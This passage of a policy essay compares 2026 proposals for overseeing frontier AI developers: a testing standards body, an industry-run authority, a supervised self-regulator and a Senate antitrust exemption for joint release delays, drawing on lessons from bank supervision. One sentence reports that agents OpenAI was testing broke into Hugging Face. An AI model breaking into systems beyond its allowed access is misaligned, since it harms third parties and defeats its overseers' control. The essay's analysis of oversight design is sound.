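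More distant oversight would give decisions to people who gain nothing from a release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The government's disputes with Anthropic are a good reason to take that proposal seriously. But banks' risk models became less informative when supervision moved to the more distant ECB, and expertise is even more concentrated inside AI companies than inside banks.

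### Four proposals from 2026

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned their own version. Thomas wants Congress to create a self-regulator that every frontier developer would have to join. A Senate bill would exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

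| Safeguard | Hassabis's plan | Companies' planned body | Thomas's self-regulator | Antitrust bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset triggers | Benchmarks decide which models need review | Common testing standards | Binding rules that an agency approves | None |
| Outside measurement | Tests up to 30 days before release | Certified auditors | Self-regulator or auditors | None |
| Signed exceptions | Not specified | Not specified | Agency has the final say | Written notice of a joint delay |
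| Review after failure | Not specified | Standards for reporting incidents | Investigations of suspected violations | None |
| Backstop | Possible joint slowdown | None | None | Makes joint delays legal |
| Distance | Federal oversight, independent experts on the board | No government oversight | Federal agency, independent directors | Justice Department can go to court |

### The standards body and what became of it

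In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first submit models voluntarily to a testing body. Once the tests had proved effective, models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write some that developers hadn't seen, so that they couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

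A common rule for the whole American market would remove much of the reason to undercut a careful rival. The weak point is the transition, because the least careful developer could skip the tests until they became compulsory. Hassabis gave no date for that and didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

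A review shortly before release would also miss some dangers that arise earlier. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models that companies use only internally.

Nguyen and colleagues also worry about funding, since Hassabis expects most of it to come from industry. Before 2008, companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but not fund whoever defines what "safe" means. That division is sensible, but someone would have to find the rest of the money every year.

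The White House considered a similar body, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said how it would enforce its standards.

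On 29 September, six companies, including those three and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

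The companies' body would still improve on separate frameworks in one respect, because no member could rewrite the common standard alone. But the members could agree to relax it, and without legal powers the body couldn't stop a member from leaving.

### Supervised self-regulation

Thomas's proposal deals with that problem by making membership compulsory, so a developer couldn't leave for a more lenient supervisor the way Countrywide did. If a developer released a model without the required tests, the self-regulator could suspend the model, fine the developer or, in extreme cases, shut the developer down. If the self-regulator failed to act, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

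A self-regulator still depends on its members' fees when membership is compulsory. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one without putting much of its budget at risk. Thomas expects an AI self-regulator to have perhaps a dozen members. If they paid equal fees, each would supply about 8% of the budget. Fees based on revenue could make the regulator depend on its largest members as heavily as the OTS did on Washington Mutual. The developers couldn't take their fees elsewhere, but each would have a seat on the board.

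Under Thomas's proposal for keeping rules up to date, major changes would need the agency's approval after public comment, but minor ones, including adjustments to tests, could take effect at once unless the agency intervened. This creates another risk, because bank rules often weakened through similar changes in measurement. Letting only stricter tests take effect immediately would keep most of the speed while preventing tests from being loosened without the agency's approval.

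Self-regulation by brokers has failed before. In the 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. After the scandal, the SEC required more public representation on the boards of self-regulators. Thomas argues that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers much more closely than thousands of brokers. That is probably true for detecting hidden fraud, but a dozen companies can also agree among themselves more easily than thousands of brokers can.

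Thomas also writes that competition left Anthropic no choice but to abandon its safety commitment. That claim is hard to accept in full now that Anthropic has unilaterally delayed training.

### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

If competitors agree to delay their products, American courts may treat the agreement as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A Just Security article argues that fear of such rulings keeps companies from cooperating on safety. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation. People who helped develop the Senate bill wrote the article, so it isn't neutral, but it acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

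The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would protect companies that share information about serious risks, such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. A court could still stop them if the government showed that their agreement was likely to increase overall danger.

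Congress did something similar for cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was generally acceptable, but companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law. A 2015 law gave them an explicit exemption. But sharing a warning about an attack is a much smaller step than agreeing not to release a product, so the precedent supports the bill's information-sharing half better than its half on delays.

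The bill would let cautious companies agree to a joint delay, but it wouldn't require a reluctant one to join. It also differs from the signed exceptions in banking, because the companies only have to notify the Justice Department of the delay, not get its approval, and the notice stays secret. The bill's protection for information-sharing expressly doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts. The bill doesn't repeat this limit for joint delays, so the main safeguard there is the companies' duty to prove their purpose.

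It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. ProMarket points out that companies can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement. Just Security replies that an answer often takes months. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Official guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

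### Rules that protect the leaders

The main objection to all these proposals is that the leading companies would use them against rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Smaller developers have also complained about the government's private rules for reviewing models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

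The weaker version of this objection is that the cost of compliance burdens small developers more. If testing costs $50 million, it adds 1% to the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion but 50% to the budget of one that spends $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Thomas argues that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford the tests. The exemption works only if its threshold rises with the technology, because a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary start-ups.

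Control over the standards is a more serious worry. A developer that sells access to a model it runs on its own computers can monitor how people use it, while one that publishes the weights can't. If companies that sell access write the rules, they may make monitoring compulsory for everyone. That might be justified for the most dangerous models, but companies that would gain from the requirement shouldn't be the ones to decide. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board.

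Joint delays could favour the leader even if they applied equally to every company. Suppose one company has the best model on the market and a rival is about to release a better one. A three-month freeze on new releases would give the leader three more months of selling the best available model. The leader could also use the time to improve its next model.

Banking offers some evidence that strict rules don't always protect established firms from competition, since leniency protected such firms too. Insolvent S&Ls drove up deposit costs for healthy ones, and Japan's zombie firms took workers and customers from better competitors. An AI developer that skips expensive safeguards can likewise take business from a more careful newcomer. So whether incumbents support or oppose a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

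The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it will be abused than the motives of the companies that ask for it. A joint delay would be harder to abuse if it had a fixed end date, covered internal use as well as release, and left a public record of who had agreed to what, but the Senate bill requires none of these.
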